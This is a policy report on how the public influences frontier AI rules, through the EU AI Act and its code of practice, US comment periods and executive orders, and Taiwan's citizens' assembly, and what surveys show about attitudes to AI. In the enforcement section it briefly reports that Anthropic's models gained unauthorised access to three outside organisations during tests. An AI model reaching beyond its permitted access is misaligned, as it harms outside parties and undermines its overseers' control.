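Elected politicians passed the European Union's law on frontier models, but appointed experts wrote much of the detail. National governments nominate the members of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, must then agree on a common text.

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. Its draft regulated AI according to how it was used. It would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications. A model with no particular purpose did not fit this scheme. In December 2022 the Council added a provision on general-purpose AI that left most details for later. Parliament went further in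 June 2023, voting 499 to 28 for binding duties on the developers of "foundation models".

Parliament then fought over those duties with France, Germany and Italy, which in November 2023 proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Two start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, hoped to compete with American companies. Negotiators reached a compromise that December after 36 hours of talks. Developers would have binding duties, with more for the most powerful models, and a voluntary code of practice would explain how to meet them.

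*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, claims the deal severely weakened the rules. That may be fair relative to Parliament's version, but the Commission's original proposal had no duties for these models. Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and it came into force on 1 August.

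### The 10²⁵ FLOP presumption

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Such a risk is, roughly, a danger that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely, harming, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights.

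Article 51 of the Act uses training compute as a proxy for this danger. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing this danger, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

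A model with 200 billion parameters would stay just below the threshold if trained on 8 trillion tokens and cross it if trained on 10 trillion. The largest Chinese training runs would probably cross it too, but they fall short of the threshold in China's proposed export controls, which is ten times higher.

Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or whether outsiders should do any of it, and leaves those questions to the code of practice.

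### Writing the code

On 30 July 2024, the AI Office invited people to help write the code. Participants had to sign up by 25 August, during the European summer holidays. The Office also ran a written consultation, which drew almost 430 submissions. The European Commission counted nearly 1,000 participants at the online opening meeting on 30 September.

The Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and write the text. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance.

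The experts published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft and less than three weeks to comment on the third. They sent more than 1,600 responses in total, according to a closing message to participants that CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, posted online. Anyone could read the third draft, but only participants and observers received the survey for commenting on it. In that respect the process was less open than a Chinese comment period, in which anyone can comment. But the experts explained in the second draft what they had changed and why. IAP2's "consult" step requires such an explanation, and the CAC does not provide one.

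Companies that develop models also had separate workshops with the chairs. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, fifteen American companies made up nearly half the guest list. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and the Observatory's sources said that the organisers never sent them the promised minutes. At the ordinary meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted on which the chairs should answer. They could not unmute themselves and could respond to other speakers only with emojis.

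### Outside testing, from first draft to final code

The table follows one safety commitment, which concerns whether independent experts must test a model before its release.

| Version | What developers would have to do | Who wanted something different |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment | Some participants wanted stricter requirements, and others wanted testing to be voluntary |
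| Second draft, December 2024 | Use outside assessors if the developer cannot show that its model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacks the expertise to assess the risk itself | Developers objected to mandatory testing, while other participants insisted on it |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Use outside assessors before release in some cases | A lobby paper asked for outside assessment to be optional |
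| Final code, July 2025 | Use outside evaluators, with two exemptions | |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) left open when outside testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* narrowed the commitment to outside testing and summarised the arguments the experts had heard. Developers had complained of too few qualified assessors and feared that mandatory testing would in effect mean asking permission to release a model. The new text let a company rely on its own tests if an honest search for an assessor failed, and reject an assessor's recommendations if it recorded the disagreement. The second draft did not name the companies or organisations behind each request.

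Industry continued to oppose mandatory outside assessment. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the experts to encourage such assessment rather than require it, and only if a model posed additional risks, its developer lacked expertise, and qualified assessors were available. In the second draft, either additional risks or a lack of expertise had been enough to trigger a commitment.

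The experts required outside testing, but developers won two exemptions. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes one for models similar in safety to those already assessed and another for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. A company with a clearly more dangerous model still has to look for an outside evaluator.

Companies' requests on discrimination were more successful. The first two drafts listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for assessing this risk to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. Seven members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested in a letter that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose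 AI Code of Practice*.

The experts reasoned that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use, so the companies that build products with it should deal with discrimination. Civil society groups replied in the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) that the Act requires model developers to assess all systemic risks, whatever duties other companies have. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin calls the final version an attempt at compromise. It still leaves fundamental rights off the list of specified risks, but developers must draw up their own list of other risks that could be systemic.

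The copyright rules changed in a similar way. Another unsigned lobby paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, proposed a "reasonable efforts" standard for copyright checks. The third draft replaced a duty of "copyright due diligence" on other companies' datasets with a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Many companies were making the same argument, so the match doesn't prove that this paper caused the change. Still, outsiders can trace industry's influence much better in the EU than in China.

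### Complaints from both sides

The unequal access angered civil society groups most. They had asked for their own workshop from early on but got one only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reported that a few leading American companies again had privileged access in the final weeks.

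Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true, but a company with a large policy team and a private workshop may not need numbers to have influence. Twelve digital industry associations called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and complained about its reporting duties. Euronews (2025) reported that the American government also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

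Campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped run the process. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties could be a political problem, though they were not automatically a conflict of interest.

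The Commission did not answer the campaigners' questions before they published their report, though it had mentioned the developers' workshops when it announced the second draft. It was quicker to reassure companies. After criticism from Meta and Google in early 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden".

Companies had an advantage over other participants because a voluntary code is of little use if they refuse to sign it. Meta threatened not to sign, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative expected the Commission to concede just enough to win their signatures.

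The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they meet them.

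### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order corrections. It can also restrict or recall a model, and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked about security, monitoring and the independent external evaluations that developers had wanted to make voluntary. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined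 informal talks with the Office.

Mondaq describes the requests to model developers as legally binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information". The Act allows fines for developers who fail to comply with one. By contrast, a company does not have to reply to a simple request about an AI system, such as a finished chatbot.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests followed the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the incidents happened during tests, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose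 model excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market.

The Commission also plans to rely less on what companies tell it. *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself.

### The Omnibus delay

The rules for high-risk systems, the core of the 2021 proposal, now lag well behind those for general-purpose models. In July 2025 the Commission refused companies' requests to postpone the Act, but four months later it proposed a package of amendments, called the AI Omnibus, that would postpone the high-risk rules.

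| Type of AI system | Original date | Date under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Most high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Since proposing the Act, the Commission had come to put more emphasis on simpler rules. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) links this change to former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's innovation gap with its competitors.

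The public had little time to influence the proposal. The Commission held a four-week call for evidence on simplifying its digital rules, which closed on 14 October 2025, and published the Omnibus on 19 November without a full impact assessment. According to the environmental law group ClientEarth, the Ombudsman had criticised the Commission for rushing other omnibus packages, on environmental and farming rules.

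Parliament and the Council then had about eight months to change the text before it became law in July 2026. The final version bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Lawmakers added the ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal, after a scandal in January 2026 over sexualised images made with xAI's Grok, so public anger could still affect a law that had begun with a short consultation.

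### What an objector can do

The AI Office has an online complaint tool, but people cannot use it to report a breach of the duties for general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes separate channels for companies that build products on someone else's model and for insiders such as engineers and contractors, who can stay anonymous. A parent who suspects a developer skipped its risk assessment can use neither channel. The parent can still write to the Office or a member of Parliament, but has no formal right to a decision.

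Companies can also use the courts more easily than members of the public can. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, but someone who thinks the Commission was too lenient must normally show that its decision affects them directly and individually, which is very hard to do with a general rule or a voluntary code. They may have a better chance in a national court, which can refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice. The Commission also withdrew a proposed directive that would have helped people harmed by AI claim compensation. A revised law on defective products, which covers software, partly fills the gap from December 2026.

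Parliament voted on the Act and the Omnibus but not on the code, which needed approval only from the Commission and a board of member states' representatives. Members of Parliament could write letters, and one complained to the Ombudsman that the code appeared to allow exceptions to the Act's requirement that developers record the energy they use to build a model. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* dates the resulting inquiry to 19 February 2026. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has since asked the Commission for more clarity. She cannot force the Commission to act, and it ignored her recommendations in a case about access to a report on the social network X.

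Voters can replace their members of Parliament every five years and their national governments in separate elections. They last elected a Parliament in June 2024, after the Act was approved and before work on the code began. The Commission that took office afterwards was keener to cut regulation than its predecessor. A future Parliament could reject further delays or refuse to approve a new Commission. But it cannot propose laws, so a majority that wanted compulsory outside testing would have to persuade the Commission to propose it.

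## Public comment and executive action in the United States, and a citizens' assembly in Taiwan

Some democratic governments have accounted for public comments less well than the EU's experts did. Aaronson and Moreno studied consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. They grouped the respondents and checked how each government had publicised the consultation, what background material it had offered, and whether it had shown that it used any of the comments. They chose the three countries partly because all of them publish comments, so governments that keep comments secret would probably look worse.

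| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Open-weight models | Safe and responsible AI | National AI roadmap |
| Comment period | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Roughly one response for every | 1 million people | 50,000 people | 700,000 people |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Individuals, 36% of published responses | Academics, 58% |

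Colombia's last figure is not quite comparable because its form recorded the sector people worked in, so a professor writing only for herself would still count under academia.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration announced its consultation mainly at Washington think tanks and in the government's official journal. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that mostly insiders replied, but their own count of 241 individuals, a third of them anonymous, weakens that conclusion. Australia made more effort, holding 12 meetings as well as taking written comments. Its consultation overlapped with an official report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The scandal may have made people more eager to respond.

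The anonymous American commenters strongly favoured open-source AI. Six days before the comment period closed, the agency's head said that it had "listened to concerns", but did not describe them. Its report that July advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, which was roughly what these commenters wanted. They may have persuaded the agency, or it may have already agreed with them. Australia's officials made the influence of comments easier to judge by responding to particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual.

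### Recording views without being bound by them

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that public agencies have become very good at recording what communities think without letting it limit what the agencies do. Agencies have to prove that they consulted the public, so they turn meetings into attendance counts, coded comments and compliance reports. A request to make a police camera more accurate fits easily into these records, but a demand not to install the camera may be recorded only as a "concern". Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap". They doubt that stricter legal requirements alone would fix it, because agencies would use the same kinds of records to prove compliance.

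The evidence is 22 documents about three local government programmes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses software to score families for the risk of child maltreatment, the problem began with purchasing and design, before any community engagement. Detroit held a fully documented participation process on police surveillance, but the process changed nothing. Oakland did better. Its ordinance gives residents an unusually strong legal role when the police want surveillance technology, but it has an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the campaigners behind the ordinance immediately saw as a loophole.

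Three cases chosen to illustrate a theory cannot show how common the problem is. The theory is also hard to disprove, because Pandey and Saxena treat Detroit's failure as evidence for it and Oakland's partial success as a clarification of it. Officials who reject a demand may have understood it and disagreed.

### The AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should contain. Comments closed on 15 March, and NITRD, the federal research programme that helped run the request, lists 10,068 responses. The White House (2025) published them in April and described them as a sign of Americans' "deep interest" in the future of AI.

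About 93% of the responses came from individuals, and around 95% of those concerned copyright, often its effect on artists, according to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). IFP, a Washington think tank, used AI to sort the comments. It judged more than 90% of the individuals' responses extremely short and non-substantive, and picked out 721 from organisations as most likely to contain useful ideas. This is close to the filtering that Pandey and Saxena describe, though a think tank did it rather than an agency. But even a very short comment can take a clear position on policy, as it would if an illustrator wrote only "stop training on my drawings without paying me".

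People without expertise can also comment usefully on details if they get help with the text. In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people an AI tool for exploring two AI bills that were new to them. When the researchers asked what they would change, most wanted to know how the bills would work in practice, such as what the bills covered and who would enforce them. The study was small, but lawyers had raised similar questions about China's 2023 draft.

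The White House released the plan on 23 July 2025. *AI in every home*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, compares the plan with the public comments. The table draws on that comparison and, for open models, also on Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025).

| Subject | What commenters wanted | What the plan did |
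|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Nearly all individuals and many organisations worried about AI training on protected work | Did not mention it |
| Privacy | Many organisations wanted a national privacy law | Proposed none |
| High-risk uses | Many organisations wanted guardrails | Set none, but supported research and testing |
| Education and retraining | Many organisations wanted more | Supported both |
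| Data centres and energy | Many organisations wanted more capacity | Supported it, and proposed cutting environmental rules to speed up permits |
| Open models | Many organisations wanted support | Supported them |
| "Woke AI" | Few organisations made it a priority | Made it a top priority |
| State AI laws | Not a major theme | Told agencies to consider limiting funds for states whose rules could get in the way |

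The plan suited the companies that build frontier models. According to IFP, they commented mainly on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. But this doesn't prove that they shaped the plan. In January, before the government asked for comments, Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, so the companies had good reason to ask for what he already wanted.

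Trump did address copyright in his speech announcing the plan, arguing that enforcement should not go so far that it held back innovation. So he knew about the issue the artists had raised and disagreed with them. Neither analysis mentions an official account of what the comments changed. Still, because the White House published the comments, anyone can see what the plan left out, which nobody can do with comments sent to China's CAC.

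The plan was advisory, but three executive orders released with it were binding on federal agencies. One of them dealt with "woke AI", a subject few organisations had stressed.

### Orders and pledges without a draft

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires federal agencies to give notice of proposed rules and accept public comments on them. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored important objections. These requirements don't apply to a president's orders or companies' voluntary pledges, and the Trump administration has relied on both for frontier AI.

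In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. He had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May with technology executives present, but cancelled because he disliked the text. He told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Newsday. The final order cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), which quotes Politico calling the change a victory for the industry. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* describes several weeks of deliberation inside the White House. None of these accounts mentions a public comment period, whereas the CAC posted a draft of its 2023 rules.

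Pledges give the public even less recourse. In March 2026 seven companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, promised that their new data centres would not raise household electricity prices. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) quotes a speaker at the signing who said the companies were "making themselves accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people", but a family whose bill goes up has no obvious way to enforce the promise.

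The White House Accord of 29 September took the same form. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI agreed to internal oversight, independent assessments and monitoring by their boards. The Accord specifies no penalties, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. VOA quotes David Robinson, who formerly led safety work at OpenAI, as saying that self-regulation "is no substitute for hard law". The people who might suffer if the companies failed to supervise themselves had no formal part in the agreement.

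Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his administration's preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. VOA also names as members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the director of the government's personnel office. The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to assess risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do.

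The task force will consult technology companies, consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. They are a wider group than the Accord's signatories, and they can comment before the task force writes its recommendations. But VOA mentions no open call for comments, so a group may need an invitation. The task force has no regulatory power, so a church or consumer group that persuaded it to recommend compulsory testing would still have to persuade the president, and probably Congress.

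### States, cities, courts and elections

State legislatures offer a better chance of binding rules. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a strict bill on frontier models after companies lobbied against it. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they took comments on a draft report. The legislature passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Members of the public can report incidents too, whereas they cannot use the EU's complaint tool to report breaches of the duties for general-purpose models.

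Companies also work through state governments. New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Before signing it that December, the governor negotiated changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect in January 2027. An Illinois law covers AI in hiring and other employment decisions rather than frontier models. A job applicant who suspects an employer's software rejected her because of her race can file a charge with the state's human rights department.

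The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. It supported a moratorium on them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's law stands unless a judge or Congress overrides it.

People have also organised locally against data centres and police technology. Pandey and Saxena report that some places have responded by strengthening requirements for public input, and others by moving to prevent local review altogether. Where a hearing is held, residents can object before construction begins, which nobody living near the Abu Dhabi campus could do.

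Some authors whose concerns the Action Plan left out have obtained compensation through the courts. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the case may not help an illustrator whose drawings a company copied from a public website.

Elections are slower and less precise. Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years, and Congress could turn the Accord's promises into law or investigate AI incidents. But a voter has only one vote for each office, and may care more about prices or health care than about who tests a model.

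### Taiwan's assembly on AI and false information

Taiwan's government approached people who would probably never answer a call for comments. For an online assembly on 23 March 2024, the Ministry of Digital Affairs texted 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of under 1%. It then selected participants to match the population by sex, age and region, and recruited some digital workers separately, according to the ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*.

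The 447 participants met in 44 groups of about ten. They had a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, and watched two short videos before the discussions. Each group put forward two questions for a panel of eight experts. Participants answered the same survey before and after the afternoon's discussions, so the organisers could see who had changed their minds.

Software ran the groups by timing speakers, encouraging quiet members to talk and producing live transcripts. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, stressed in a later talk that "AI only facilitates" and that participants had to convince the others at their table. The ministry's report mentions no AI summaries of the discussions.

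The participants were more educated than the wider population, although Tang described them in the same talk as statistically the same. Of the participants, 88% had a college or postgraduate education. About 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with the organisers' target of 54%, the share in the workforce. The assembly probably heard too little from people with less schooling, who may be more vulnerable to some kinds of deception.

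The table shows how support for some proposals changed. The earlier figures come from subtracting the changes the ministry reported.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-made content | 86% | 89% |
| Platforms should make users label AI-made content | 92% | 90% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms whose use of AI harms information integrity | 90% | 86% |
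| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they pass a review | 90% | 84% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83% | 56% |

Discussion made people more cautious about most of these ideas, especially about making platforms disclose their algorithms. This should reassure officials who fear that ordinary people will demand extreme rules. But the survey did not settle the assembly's first question, whether to rely on platforms or on the government. After the discussion, 85% said that platforms should bear primary responsibility and 86% said that the government should, so at least 71% must have agreed with both.

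### Did the assembly cause Taiwan's anti-fraud law?

Tang says a package of three policies against scam advertisements became law because more than 85% of the participants were happy with it and the rest could live with it. Tang adds that, according to official sources, deepfake investment scams then fell by more than 94% during 2025.

The timing makes this look plausible. The Cabinet approved a package of anti-fraud bills on 9 May 2024, less than seven weeks after the assembly (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024). The legislature passed the main bill on 12 July (Chung, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*, 2024).

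But the government was working on fraud long before March 2024. The Cabinet adopted a two-year anti-fraud plan in July 2022 and revised it in May 2023, as the digital ministry told the legislature that month. Yu (2024) writes in *Taiwan Counters FIMI* that official priorities shifted fundamentally towards fighting fraud in 2022. Telecom and online fraud then reached a record of more than 20,000 cases in 2023, according to a study by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog. The government therefore had plenty of reason to act without an assembly.

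The bills match the assembly's proposals only in part. The assembly discussed false information in general, not mainly fraud, as Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* confirms. Participants had supported ideas similar to the bills' fines for platforms and labels on advertisements with deepfake images of people. But the bills also required large platforms to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan and check advertisers' identities, according to ECCT's *Cabinet proposes stricter anti-fraud measures* (2024). Chin's *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams* describes longer prison sentences and wider police surveillance powers. The final act also sets duties for banks, cryptocurrency businesses and telecoms companies, according to an official's guide to the act. None of these other measures was among the proposals in the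 assembly's survey.

Tang has said that the ideas of full liability for victims' losses and slower connections to a platform's videos came from the assembly. The published survey results include neither idea, nor any vote on a bundle of policies. Participants may have raised both ideas in their groups, but the results do not show 85% support for them.

Other official accounts describe a smaller role for the assembly. The digital ministry wrote only that the results aligned with the Cabinet's draft. In November 2024 the Cabinet credited the interior ministry and other agencies with preparing the act, and mentioned strong support from all parties and the public. In *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, Liu (2024) lists changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour as the assembly's effects, but not a change in the law.

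The assembly probably helped by showing that the public would support strict duties for platforms, and it may have strengthened the case for labels, but the act would very likely have passed without it. Even a 94% fall in one type of scam would be better evidence of how the act was enforced than of why it passed. The digital ministry's rules allow a fine of up to NT$25 million (about $780,000) if a large platform leaves a scam advertisement up for 24 hours after a government notice (Shan, 2024, *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules*).

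A smaller effect is better documented. On 17 April 2024, less than a month after the assembly, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss detecting AI-made content and sending their language models to a new state testing centre. Meta and OpenAI preliminarily agreed to the testing, according to the ministry's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Is Committed to Promoting Trustworthy AI*. In the assembly, 88% of participants had wanted the centre to test models for information integrity. The ministry already planned to test models, but it could now cite participants' views to the companies.

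Taiwan used a more conventional method, public comment, for its broader AI law. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy, published a draft AI Basic Act in July 2024 and took comments for 60 days. The legislature passed the act in December 2025. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Alignment Assemblies* explains that the ministry had run assemblies since 2023 so that citizens could help decide the direction of AI. But the act mostly sets out principles, such as privacy, transparency and accountability, that few participants or commenters would have opposed. Later rules will settle harder questions, including how to classify risky systems, so people will need another chance to comment if they are to influence those decisions.

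## What surveys show about public support for AI under different regimes

Surveys can reach people who would never write to a ministry, even in countries without competitive elections. Five large surveys from 2025 asked about AI in many countries. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) was the widest, run at the University of Melbourne with funding from the consultancy KPMG. The polling company Ipsos ran two of the others. Results from its annual AI Monitor appear in Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Google paid for the survey behind *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026). The remaining two are Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* and *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), from the public relations company Edelman.

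| Survey | When | Sample | How people answered | Non-democratic cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025 | 48,340 people in 47 countries | Online | China, Saudi Arabia, UAE |
| Pew Research Center | January to June 2025 | 28,333 people in 24 countries, plus two separate American samples | By phone, face to face or through a recruited panel | None |
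| Ipsos AI Monitor | March to April 2025 | 23,216 people in 30 countries | Mostly online | China, for some questions |
| Ipsos for Google | September to October 2025 | About 21,000 people in 21 countries | Online | UAE |
| Edelman | October 2025 | 5,000 people in 5 countries | Online | China |

None of them covers Vietnam, Kazakhstan or Russia.

### Excitement, trust and the wish for rules

People can be enthusiastic about AI without supporting the way their government handles it, though news reports often treat the two as the same. A student may love her chatbot but distrust the ministry that regulates it and want stricter rules.

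Enthusiasm for AI is much higher in China than in the West. Edelman asked people how they felt about "the growing use of AI" on a five-point scale from rejecting it to embracing it. In China, 54% embraced it and 10% rejected it, compared with 17% and 49% in the United States. The British and German figures were close to the American ones. In the AI Monitor, China and Indonesia had the highest shares of people who were excited about AI products. Data from the Gulf are less complete, but over 20% of people in the UAE told Ipsos they were "extremely excited" about using AI for companionship.

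Survey figures on support for AI depend on the question asked. Telum Media's *AI trust higher among Chinese public than in the West* (2025) reports that 87% of Edelman's Chinese respondents trusted AI. In the Melbourne study, 68% of people in China were willing to trust it. Pew offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, and it was the most common choice, with a median of 42% across 25 countries. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited.

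Trust in government to regulate AI does not closely follow regime type. In the AI Monitor, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in Stanford HAI's chart, which leaves out China. The share was almost as low, at 33%, in Hungary, the EU's only electoral autocracy at the time. It was 39% in Britain, 42% in France, 49% in Germany and 61% in Poland. The highest share was 81%, in Singapore, where one party has governed since before independence.

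The nearest published figures for China and the Gulf come from Gillespie and colleagues, who asked how much confidence people had in their government to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. In China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, between 65% and 90% had at least moderate confidence, but the share was in the same range in India, Singapore and Norway, a liberal democracy. At least half of Americans had low confidence. These figures don't measure whether people trust their government to restrain AI companies, since someone could trust a government to use AI well in hospitals and still doubt that it would restrain a company it owns.

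Small differences in wording can matter more than differences between countries. In surveys conducted at about the same time, Ipsos asked people whether they trusted their government to regulate AI, while Pew asked whether they trusted their country to regulate it effectively (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). In the United States, 31% trusted their government and 44% trusted their country. In Germany, the Netherlands and Australia, just under half trusted their government, but about two-thirds or more trusted their country. "Country" may make people think of courts and regulators as well as the politicians in office, though differences in survey methods may also explain some of the gap.

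Party politics also affects the answers. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Some of the low American trust therefore comes from people who wanted a different president. China has no legal opposition party, so a gap in trust between the two countries partly reflects political competition and would exist even if both governments regulated AI equally well.

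Demand for stricter rules is the hardest of the three to measure. Across the 47 countries in the Melbourne study, 70% of people thought AI regulation was necessary and 43% thought current laws were adequate. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG's summary for China, gives figures of 63% and 69%. Because these total 132%, at least 32% of Chinese respondents must have thought both that regulation was necessary and that current laws were adequate. A person can hold both views by valuing the rules already in place, so the 63% does not show demand for stricter ones.

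An American survey, also in the AI Index, asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Of those surveyed, 41% said not far enough, 27% said too far, and about a third were unsure. An Ipsos survey for Google asked people to choose between advancing science and medicine through AI and protecting affected industries through regulation. Respondents favored advancing science and medicine by 53% to 47% in the UAE and by 53% to 44% in the United States. The results were nearly the same despite the countries' very different governments, but because the question was about protecting industries, they provide little evidence of whether people want dangerous models tested.

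### What Chinese respondents said about risk

In the Melbourne study, 67% of Chinese respondents were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, and 51% had experienced or seen some, most often inaccurate results. But only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Demand for action was strongest on AI-generated false information, which 86% wanted laws and other measures to combat.

The published Chinese results from these surveys give no figures for fear of losing control of AI or support for slowing its development. The 67% could include both people who fear human extinction and people who are tired of wrong answers to everyday questions. The missing figures are a serious gap because China's government has rejected American calls for a slower pace, and the available surveys do not show whether the public agrees.

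### Why the answers are hard to compare

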